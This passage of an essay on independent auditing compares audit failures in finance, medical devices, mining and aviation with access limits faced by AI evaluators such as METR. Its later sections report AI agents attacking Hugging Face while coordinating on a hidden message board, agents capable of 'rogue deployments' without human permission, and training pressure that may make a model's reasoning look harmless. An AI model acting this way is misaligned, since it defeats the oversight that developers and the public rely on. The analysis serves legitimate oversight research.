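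In 2013 the two countries agreed to share some audit documents for enforcement cases, but the agreement did not allow regular inspections. Pressure grew in April 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had fabricated sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. Under the act, the SEC had to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign authority had prevented inspections of its auditor for three years in a row.

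The penalty fell on the companies, which had not refused anything. This was harsh on honest companies, but it gave China's government a reason to compromise, because a ban would have cut off many of the country's largest businesses from American investors. Fining the audit firms would probably have created much less pressure.

In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. The following year the SEC began publishing the names of companies at risk and eventually listed more than 100. In August 2022 five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later, American and Chinese regulators reached an agreement.

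The PCAOB said the agreement gave it sole discretion over which firms and audits to inspect, access to complete, unredacted working papers, and the right to interview everyone involved. Inspectors could use view-only procedures for some sensitive information, such as personal data. This addressed a legitimate concern about confidentiality without letting the Chinese side decide what the inspectors could read. China's securities regulator instead emphasised that the Americans would obtain papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews.

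The PCAOB therefore tested the agreement before accepting that it had full access. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December 2022 it announced that it had obtained complete access, and it withdrew its earlier determination. That month, Congress reduced the waiting period for a trading ban from three years to two.

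The inspection reports, published in May 2023, identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. A deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, not that the company's accounts were false. The PCAOB deliberately picks risky audits, and it said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. Still, investors had relied for years on audits with weaknesses that American inspectors had been unable to see.

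If the Chinese authorities obstruct inspections again, the PCAOB can issue a new determination and restart the two-year period. In September 2025 the SEC set up a task force on fraud by foreign companies, which also examines auditors and others who help them enter American markets. But the threat of a trading ban depends on regular inspections, and with a smaller or less demanding programme the PCAOB might miss a gradual loss of access.

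China's government gave in less than two years after the act became law. The threat was credible because the PCAOB decided for itself whether its access was complete, and the consequences were automatic if it decided that it wasn't. If the SEC had needed to prove that each company was hiding something, the dispute would probably have lasted much longer.

### Examiners with desks inside the bank

Bank supervision is the closest older model for embedded evaluators. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, assigns teams of examiners to the largest banks year-round. By law, they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can't replace an examiner who asks awkward questions, and corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime.

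Banks pay for this supervision through compulsory charges, but they can't choose their examiners or negotiate what those examiners can access. A bank can sometimes change its supervisor, however, by changing its type of licence. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in 2007, moving from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Congress later abolished that office and restricted such moves by troubled banks.

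Bank law also addresses legal privilege. Since 2006, a US bank has been able to show privileged documents to its supervisor without losing the right to withhold them from others. This removes one of the best reasons for withholding a lawyer's analysis of an incident from an examiner. The protection applies to government supervisors, so an AI developer couldn't rely on it when sharing similar documents with a private evaluator.

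In return for deep access, supervisors keep most of what they learn secret. Banks can't publish their examination reports or ratings, and customers seldom find out about a problem before the supervisor takes public action. This secrecy may encourage banks to be candid and reduce the risk of panic, but outsiders can't easily check whether examiners have become too friendly with the bank. Senior examiners have to wait a year after leaving the supervisor before working for a bank they examined.

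Access and legal powers don't guarantee that anyone will act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was or done enough to make it fix the problems they found.

### Medical device inspectors who arrive without notice

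In the European Union, the manufacturer of a higher-risk medical device has to obtain a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved to check devices and the factories that make them. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, much as a company hires an auditor.

Notified bodies used to arrange their visits in advance, which gave manufacturers time to prepare. The EU tightened the rules after a French company hid its use of industrial silicone in breast implants from its notified body. The 2017 medical device regulation requires an inspection at least every 12 months and an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The notified body may not reveal its schedule for unannounced visits and must test samples from the production line or the market. A manufacturer that refuses to cooperate could lose its certificate and, with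 it, the right to sell the device in the EU.

A surprise visit once in five years is a weak check on its own. If a factory used the wrong material for six months, one visit at a random time in those five years would have about a 10% chance of catching it in that period. Sampling devices from the market improves the odds, because faulty ones may still be on sale after the factory has gone back to the right material.

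The regulation also tries to prevent manufacturers from shopping for a lenient inspector. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it has to declare any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. If it withdraws an application before the notified body decides, that body has to inform the others. A manufacturer can still ask around informally before it applies, but it can't secretly collect several formal assessments and use only the most favourable.

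Surprise inspections might work better for AI evaluators than for factory inspectors, because a developer's logs can survive long after the events they describe. An evaluator could pick a past date at random and ask for that day's records. This would work only if the developer couldn't choose which logs to delete.

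## Cases in which audited companies shaped the audit

Investigators, courts and participants have left enough records of six cases to reconstruct how a company influenced what an auditor saw or wrote. One is the breast implant scandal that led to the EU's surprise inspections. In several of the cases, the people involved still disagree about what happened.

### Promontory and Standard Chartered

In early 2010 the British bank Standard Chartered told regulators that it had engaged in conduct related to evading US sanctions. Its lawyers hired Promontory Financial Group, a consulting firm, to review years of payments and report its findings. New York's financial regulator relied partly on that work in 2012, when it settled with the bank for $340 million over roughly 59,000 payments for Iranian customers, worth about $250 billion.

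Promontory could read the payment records, but the bank and its lawyers later influenced its reports by commenting on drafts. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015), Promontory repeatedly softened its reports, sometimes because the bank or its lawyers asked and sometimes on its own initiative.

| In the draft | After the change |
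|---|---|
| A review of whether the bank had processed Iranian payments in a way that might hide information or evade screening | A review of whether the bank had "treated differently" payments for Iranian companies |
| Transactions that "should be called to the attention of authorities" | Transactions that "may be of interest to the authorities" |
| A slide title giving the number of payments that might break sanctions (77) | "Categories identified in Amendment Analysis" |
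| The heading "New Potential Violations" | No heading |
| Names of certain branches, with the volume and value of their payments | No names or figures |

Most of the new wording is arguably true, so a regulator reading only the final version would have had little reason to object. The choice of charts was more misleading. Promontory had plotted potential violations over time, and it included the chart for Jersey, where they were falling, but left out the charts for Dubai, where they had risen more than eightfold between 2001 and 2004. An analyst had predicted "strong pushback" from the bank and its lawyers against such "painful information", so Promontory may have left the Dubai charts out without the bank asking.

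Promontory earned $54.5 million from the project and another $12.4 million from other work for the bank between 2007 and 2014. One senior analyst wrote that the most important thing was to finish "without jeopardizing our relationship" with the client. Such a relationship gives a firm what economists call quasi-rents, the profits it would lose if the client left.

Some of the edits had a defence, because the bank's lawyers had told Promontory that the US sanctions office preferred not to see the word "violation" and that a consultant shouldn't make legal judgements. This defence is less persuasive because Promontory's own project plans used "potential violations" throughout, and the bank's lawyers used the phrase in a submission to the same office. Witnesses also gave innocent explanations for their emails. A former analyst testified that a request to make some language "more bland" meant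 making it more accurate. The regulator did not find such testimony credible, though the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that some of the staff may have sincerely believed they were being objective.

Promontory also left out two payments that it discovered after submitting a report, even though it knew they belonged in it. Unlike bland wording, this omission left readers no way to recover the missing facts.

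In August 2015 the regulator said it would stop letting banks share confidential supervisory information with Promontory, which in practice barred the firm from much of its New York work. Promontory called this "regulatory overreach" (Zagaris, 2016) and vowed to sue, according to American Banker's *Promontory to Pay $15M, Negotiates NY Ban Down to Six Months*. Two weeks later the parties settled. Under the terms set out in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, Promontory paid $15 million, a little over a quarter of its revenue from the project, and for six months took on no new work that needed the confidential information. It accepted that in some instances it had not met the regulator's "current requirements", which left open whether it had broken any rule in force in 2010.

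The settlement also requires Promontory to document every change it makes to a regulatory report at the suggestion of a client or its lawyers. An AI evaluator could easily keep and publish a similar log. A log would have exposed the request to delete the branches, but probably not the decision to omit the Dubai charts, which an analyst had expected the bank to dislike.

### The Brumadinho dam

Promontory kept its client by adjusting its reports. Prosecutors in Brazil allege that the mining company Vale replaced auditors who wouldn't adjust theirs.

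On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at Vale's Córrego do Feijão mine, near Brumadinho, killing 270 people, or 272 in counts that include two unborn children. Four months earlier the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable. Every dam of this kind needs such a declaration twice a year and has to stop operating without one (Último Segundo, *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho*, 2026).

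Vale chose the firm that would decide whether to certify its dam. Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam* reports prosecutors' claim that Vale replaced a firm reluctant to approve the dam with a willing one, and had done the same elsewhere. The prosecutors attributed the practice to a unit that Vale had created to improve safety after another deadly dam collapse in 2015.

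TÜV SÜD based its declaration on a safety factor of 1.09, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is a structure's strength divided by the load on it, so the dam's calculated strength exceeded its load by 9%. Specialists advising Vale had recommended a factor of at least 1.3. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* describes the central accusation, that TÜV SÜD's employees saw that the dam fell short and switched to a faulty calculation method instead of refusing to sign.

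The main dispute is over what the auditors knew. Prosecutors have internal emails from May 2018 that they say show TÜV SÜD employees knew the Brumadinho dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. The victims' lawyers say staff warned in these emails that TÜV SÜD could lose contracts if it refused to certify the dam. *Vale–Tüv Süd collusion said to have caused tragedy in Brumadinho* (Rodrigues, 2020) reports that prosecutors accuse both companies of knowing how critical the dam's condition was and keeping it from the authorities and the public.

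TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. It says that the dam was stable when its subsidiary signed, that qualified engineers followed Brazilian law and technical standards, and that the German parent took no part. It also told TNOnline (*Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*) that government inspectors had visited in November 2018 and found no safety problem.

Vale could have obtained a misleading certificate by shopping for an auditor, much as issuers shop for ratings in the model by Bolton and colleagues, even if TÜV SÜD's engineers sincerely trusted their method. A rule requiring Vale to report every firm it approached and what each concluded would have alerted the mining regulator, even if no one acted in bad faith.

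A committee that Vale's board commissioned, led by a former Supreme Court judge, found that the company had received signs of the dam's fragility as early as 2003. Vale's general counsel responded that the committee had found nothing new or surprising, according to Engineering News' *Vale says 'no new facts' in internal report on deadly dam disaster* (2020).

The main court cases remain open nearly eight years after the collapse. Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 employees of the two companies in January 2020. Evidence hearings in the federal criminal case began only in February 2026, and the court has planned 76 sessions through May 2027, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026). The 17 defendants include both companies and, according to Portal do Holanda's *Após 7 anos, Justiça inicia audiências sobre a tragédia de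 Brumadinho* (2026), 11 people from Vale and four from TÜV SÜD. In June, Costa (2026) reported in *Brumadinho* that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice was considering requests that could void the criminal case.

In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are claiming more than €600 million from TÜV SÜD. The court heard an expert on Brazilian law in May 2026 and started questioning TÜV SÜD's engineers on 2 December. It has also appointed a geotechnical expert to assess whether the dam's safety factor of 1.09 was enough, and observers expect a decision in 2027. A separate criminal investigation in Germany may run out of time. Folhapress reports a ten-year limit, and *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by the human rights group ECCHR, notes that Munich prosecutors still haven't charged anyone.

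Of these disputes, only the one over what Vale told investors has ended. The SEC accused the company of assuring them that its dams were safe when this one failed to meet international standards. Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle (SEC, *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges*, 2023). It stressed that it neither admitted nor denied the claims, and that the SEC would not oppose dismissal of those alleging fraudulent or reckless intent.

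### PIP breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

An auditor can also approve a dangerous product without suspecting anything. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company separate from TÜV SÜD, certified PIP's quality system as its notified body.

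TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time. PIP used the warning to hide the industrial silicone it used in its implants and the paperwork that mentioned it. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested during that period. Surgeons and patients across Europe relied on the certificate it published. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, PIP went bankrupt, and a French court later sent its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison.

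Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP's implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to Taylor Wessing (2017), she argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company wasn't using medical-grade silicone. For example, if a factory makes 1,000 implants but its invoices show enough approved gel for only 200, an inspector can infer that it used another material without seeing it happen.

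The German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that regular, announced inspections were sufficient as long as nothing suggested improper practices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*. It also held that a notified body's work was not meant to protect patients.

The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2017 that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. A notified body did have to take the necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The judges disagreed with the appeal court about whom the system protects. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the judges confirmed the notified body's role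 was meant to protect the people who end up with the device, but left national courts to decide whether those people could claim compensation from the notified body.

An auditor's duty to investigate offers little protection if it begins only when evidence of a problem appears and the audited company controls that evidence. As long as PIP kept each announced visit uneventful, TÜV Rheinland had no legal duty to examine the invoices that would have made it suspicious. An AI evaluator would face the same problem if its contract let it request incident records only after showing that an incident had probably occurred.

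Courts have disagreed about who should pay for this. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* contrasts early German decisions in TÜV Rheinland's favour with a 2013 ruling by a French court in Toulon, which held it liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but accepted in another case in 2020 that a notified body could in principle owe patients compensation. French appeal courts first cleared TÜV Rheinland and then, in 2021, found that it had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has always presented itself as another victim of PIP's fraud. That may be true, but a careful inspector might still have asked to see the invoices.

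### Boeing's safety delegates

PIP had to prepare for visitors. Boeing employed many of the people who checked its work.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it lets qualified employees of the manufacturer approve some parts on its behalf. Until 2009, these delegates at Boeing dealt directly with the FAA. After that, Boeing chose the delegates, and they reported to Boeing managers. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the results of this change after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

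Software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots, contributed to both crashes. It relied on a single sensor, which gave a false reading in both cases. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds. In 2012, a test pilot in Boeing's own simulator had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. The House committee found that four of the FAA's delegates at Boeing knew about this test and did not tell the FAA.

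These delegates had access that outside auditors usually lack. They worked in the building, knew their colleagues and could follow the design as it changed. But their careers depended on the company. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These answers are perceptions rather than proven cases, and the delegates who felt most strongly may have been more likely to respond. Still, 39% is a large share for people whose job was to represent the regulator.

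The FAA's own staff were also missing information, so the delegates' divided loyalty is only part of the explanation. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could act at lower speeds and move the tail much further. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know about the change when they agreed that the flight manual could omit MCAS. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived these officials. A jury acquitted the one pilot who stood trial. Government engineers in the delegates' place would not have had the same conflict of interest, but someone would still have had to tell them about the redesign.

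The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Regulators around the world grounded it after the second crash, and it returned to service in the United States at the end of 2020. Congress then gave the FAA the power to approve individual delegates and made it illegal for the manufacturer to interfere with their work, but it kept the delegation system, and the delegates still work for Boeing. The FAA had also taken back responsibility for issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, but it returned part of that responsibility to Boeing in September 2025.

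AI developers change their systems far more often than aircraft manufacturers do. If an evaluator examines a model in May and engineers give it new tools in June, the evaluator may not know about the change, and a report that was correct when written may mislead people who read it in July.

### Meta's election studies

Meta's research on the 2020 US election is the closest of the six cases to an AI evaluation. Meta invited outside academics to study how its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, affected political attitudes. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team.

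On paper, the terms gave the academics considerable independence. They took no payment from Meta and had final say over the content of their papers. They registered their plans before seeing the results, so that nobody could drop an inconvenient question unnoticed. Meta could check manuscripts for breaches of privacy or other legal obligations, but couldn't block a paper over its findings. Meta also let Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe the project and report on it.

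Wagner published his verdict in *Science* in July 2023, alongside the first results. He judged the research rigorous and ethical but concluded that it shouldn't be a model for future work between companies and academics. He said the researchers had "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data and ran the analyses, so the academics relied on them to learn what data existed and what it meant, and couldn't ask for measurements nobody had mentioned to them.

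In one experiment, the researchers gave some users a chronological feed instead of the one chosen by Meta's algorithm. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but the change had no detectable effect on political polarisation over three months. Meta presented the first studies as evidence that its platforms alone were not causing harmful polarisation. Some of the academics thought this claim went further than the results allowed.

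A second dispute began in September 2024, when Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues, mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to the Facebook feed around the election, while the experiment was running. They estimated that the share of misinformation in what users saw fell by at least 24%. If so, the experiment had compared the time-ordered feed with a version of the algorithm that showed unusually little misinformation, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the ordinary version protects people from it.

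The researchers stood by their findings, replying that they had measured the effect of the algorithm as it operated during the study and had warned that results could differ at another time. Meta responded that it had publicly announced its emergency election measures. The editors of *Science* published the criticism and didn't require a correction. The paper's numbers may well be right, and the disagreement is about what they apply to.

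The academics' editorial control over the paper could not prevent this problem, because the company controlled what they were measuring. An evaluator studying how an AI developer's model behaves in public use would similarly want a dated list of every change to the model and its safeguards during the test, including changes made for good reasons.

### Wirecard and the report that listed the gaps

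Wirecard, the German payments company, gave incomplete evidence to two auditors. EY approved the company's accounts for about a decade, while KPMG spent six months on a special investigation and publicly reported what it could not verify.

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2019 that Wirecard appeared to be inflating its sales and profits. The company's supervisory board responded by hiring KPMG and promising to publish the findings. Much of the doubtful business supposedly ran through partner companies in Asia and the Middle East, with the proceeds in accounts controlled by trustees. When KPMG asked for the underlying records, Wirecard supplied some late and others not at all. It also postponed interviews and couldn't get its partners to cooperate.

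KPMG reported on 28 April 2020 that it could not confirm that the partners' revenues from 2016 to 2018 existed or that about €1 billion in cash was where Wirecard claimed. It described the obstacles but did not accuse anyone of fraud, because it lacked the evidence. Less than a week earlier, Wirecard had told investors that KPMG had found nothing to support the accusation of false accounting, which made the failure to find evidence sound like a good result.

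Investors weren't convinced, and Wirecard's shares lost about a quarter of their value that day. In June EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it couldn't confirm €1.9 billion in cash, which had probably never existed. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June, 58 days after the report.

EY had stronger legal rights than KPMG because, as the statutory auditor, it could demand records from the company under German law, while KPMG depended on its contract. But for several years EY accepted a trustee's confirmations of the money without getting reliable confirmation directly from the bank. EY has argued that the fraud was elaborate and designed to deceive auditors. Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its duties, and in 2023 fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

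Circumstances also helped KPMG. It had a single assignment, so it had less to lose by disappointing the client. Journalists had already published specific allegations, so KPMG knew where to look and investors were more suspicious of any gap. The promise to publish was public, which meant Wirecard couldn't withhold the report without drawing attention. Without press coverage, an evaluator might write an equally frank list of missing evidence that few people read.

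### Audits that left no scandal

Case reports can't establish how often companies succeed in shaping an audit. Suppose companies press 100 auditors to soften their findings, and researchers learn about an audit only if it leads to a scandal. If 90 auditors refuse and half of the ten softened reports lead to scandals, researchers will find five cases, all of them failures. They will find the same number if 90 auditors give in but only five of the softened reports conceal something that later goes badly wrong.

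Hindsight also affects how people interpret the surviving evidence. The investigators who examined Promontory and TÜV SÜD read old emails already knowing that something had gone wrong, and a remark about keeping a client happy seems more sinister after a fine or a disaster. Similar remarks probably exist in the files of firms that wrote accurate reports. The record is also fullest where someone could force companies to hand over documents. Promontory's edits became public because a regulator collected thousands of documents and questioned seven witnesses under oath.

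When an auditor refuses to sign and the company fixes the fault, there may be nothing to investigate. Vale allegedly replaced a firm that was reluctant to certify the Brumadinho dam, and prosecutors uncovered this because they were investigating the 270 deaths caused by the dam's collapse. If Vale had listened to the firm and strengthened the dam, the firm's refusal would probably never have become public.

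## How access shaped AI audits before embedded evaluation

Most of the public record of AI audits from 2023 to August 2026 comes from the auditors, who could describe their work only as far as their terms allowed. Developers gave outsiders access to much more over those years, but still decided how much access to give.

### Tests that METR would not call audits

In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where METR began, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI gave ARC several early versions but not the final one that the public would use, and didn't let it fine-tune the model, which means training it further for particular tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the final version could handle longer inputs and solve problems better, and that these improvements were relevant to some of the limits ARC had observed. It said that ARC would have to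 test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

METR later said that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release. The companies also gave it computing credits.

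The developer also sets the deadline for testing before release. Suppose a company promises to provide a model 15 working days before release, and the evaluator needs five days to get its tests running and three to write up the results. That leaves seven days for testing. If the model arrives five days late and the release date stays the same, the evaluator has only two. It has lost more than two-thirds of its testing time without the company refusing anything. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator may have to choose between testing an early version thoroughly and testing the final one in a hurry.

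### A contract that hid the sponsor

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, according to Fortune (2025). On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%, and Epoch first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support.

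Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 launch, so for several weeks it couldn't tell readers that one of the companies it was testing had paid for the benchmark.

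One of Epoch's contractors complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong. Mathematicians had signed agreements to keep their problems secret, and many didn't know that OpenAI had access to the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who the funder was, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. However, Epoch has said that it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told only some of them, so the contract doesn't explain why many others didn't know about any AI sponsor.

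o3's score may still have been genuine. Epoch's lead mathematician believed it was, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, though only verbally. Commenters on the post pointed out that OpenAI could still use them to compare versions of a model during development, an advantage its competitors didn't have. To address the problem, Epoch set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

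FrontierMath tests mathematical ability and wasn't a safety audit, but a safety evaluator could sign a similar clause. Its readers would then have no reason to ask whether the evaluator was independent of the sponsor.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

By 2025 METR could read much more. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

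From 20 August, a small METR team could compare the full text with the version Anthropic planned to publish. The team also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. They could question Anthropic's staff in writing and on calls.

METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. METR had asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This reasoning is less useful for spotting bad intentions if training has taught the model to make it look harmless. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After investigating further in response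 to METR's request for details, it found that the pressure might not have been negligible. If METR had been limited to reading the documents, it would probably have accepted the first answer.

METR published the checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers. To check the answers for misrepresentation, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic agreed, invited volunteers, and let METR contact other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check because, if one in five relevant employees knew of a discrepancy, a randomly chosen interviewee would be unaware of it 80% of the time. Five such interviewees would all be unaware of it only about a third of the time. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing behind its models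 had grown.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions, which covered details of how it filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ between generations, and its internal research. METR judged the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. It said that only those about the growth in computing and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 mattered to its own conclusions. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in general terms what it had shared. Readers still had to trust METR about the redacted contents, but they knew which redactions affected its conclusions. METR did not assess omissions in this way when it reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report in 2026.

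Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, as their non-disclosure agreement required. Anthropic made no changes, and METR said the process had not affected its conclusions or tone. METR understood that Anthropic would check only for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions, but this understanding was informal. A company facing a much harsher assessment might interpret the same agreement differently.

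An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three and nine. METR explained that Anthropic had addressed many of the issues by revising its report, and that some of the remaining issues were new. This is plausible, because both documents went through several drafts. But the count could also fall because a reviewer softened its view, and readers can't rule this out without a list of the removed issues and the reason for removing each one.

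METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, although it thought some of the company's arguments were overconfident. The review is therefore limited evidence of how the arrangement would have worked if METR had thought the models were dangerous.

METR says on its site that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but that companies have provided it with access and tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for use of their models.

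### Four developers in one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used AI agents internally. Some companies also privately reported incidents in which agents had misbehaved. One METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, to test how the company monitors its agents. This arrangement was close to the embedded evaluation that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted more widely later in the year.

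METR assessed the companies' practices over a period instead of testing one model before its release, so its deadline didn't depend on a product launch. It said the breadth and depth of its access let it reach a conclusion about risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR wrote this in an update for its supporters, so it had a reason to stress the project's success. Still, access to internal models was a substantial change from the access it had to early versions of GPT-4.

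METR's main conclusion was that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also found that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, METR prepared a private report for each company and a public report in which the companies' say was limited to non-public facts. A private report can describe a weakness in detail without helping an attacker, but the public can't check whether the company fixes the weakness. Working with four developers also made METR less dependent on any one of them.

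### Two days at OpenAI that became six

OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack was narrower than METR wanted. The investigators couldn't run the models involved or analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside experts should be able to do both when serious incidents occur.

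According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let two METR researchers and one from Redwood answer seven questions about what the agents had done between 26 June and 13 July, and why. METR had already proposed similar versions of six of these, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

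The agreement excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, that helped OpenAI validate key findings. But METR and Redwood could not give the public an independent view on whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack.

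Their main evidence was a collection of transcripts and messages, which grew with each visit. Each transcript recorded what one agent did and how it reasoned. The agents had left the messages for each other on an improvised message board.

| Visit | Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more. The full set of messages arrived late on the last day | A draft stating that the investigators could not draw confident conclusions |
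| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to analyse them and question staff | A longer draft warning that most of the relevant activity was probably missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, making about 1,300 in total | An estimate that they now had just over 90% of the activity on the message board |

After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could clearly describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted, saying the full data would take substantial extra time to assemble.

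To measure the gap, the investigators then took a random sample of messages and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. For 15 messages about the attack, they found the agent only three times. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. On 12 August, it invited the investigators back to examine a fuller set.

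OpenAI had selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the gap may not have been an attempt to mislead anyone. But seeing the rest changed the investigators' understanding. Until the last visit, they had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had stopped after the second visit, they could have written an honest report that misidentified one of the most important participants.

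OpenAI decided whether to give the investigators the fuller set of records, and the threat that they would publish a frank account of what was missing may have influenced that decision. Without the fuller set, OpenAI would have had to release its own findings alongside an independent report warning that the investigators had seen only a minority of the evidence. But OpenAI's investigation was still under way, and the company may simply have needed more time to collect the records.

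### What remained under OpenAI's control

The investigators never had access to the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had to request datasets because they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI granted several of these requests. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They relied on the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, and saw no evidence of redaction.

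The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They warned that its analysis tended to reflect the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. A competitor's model might have been more independent, but using one could have meant sending that company OpenAI's confidential records.

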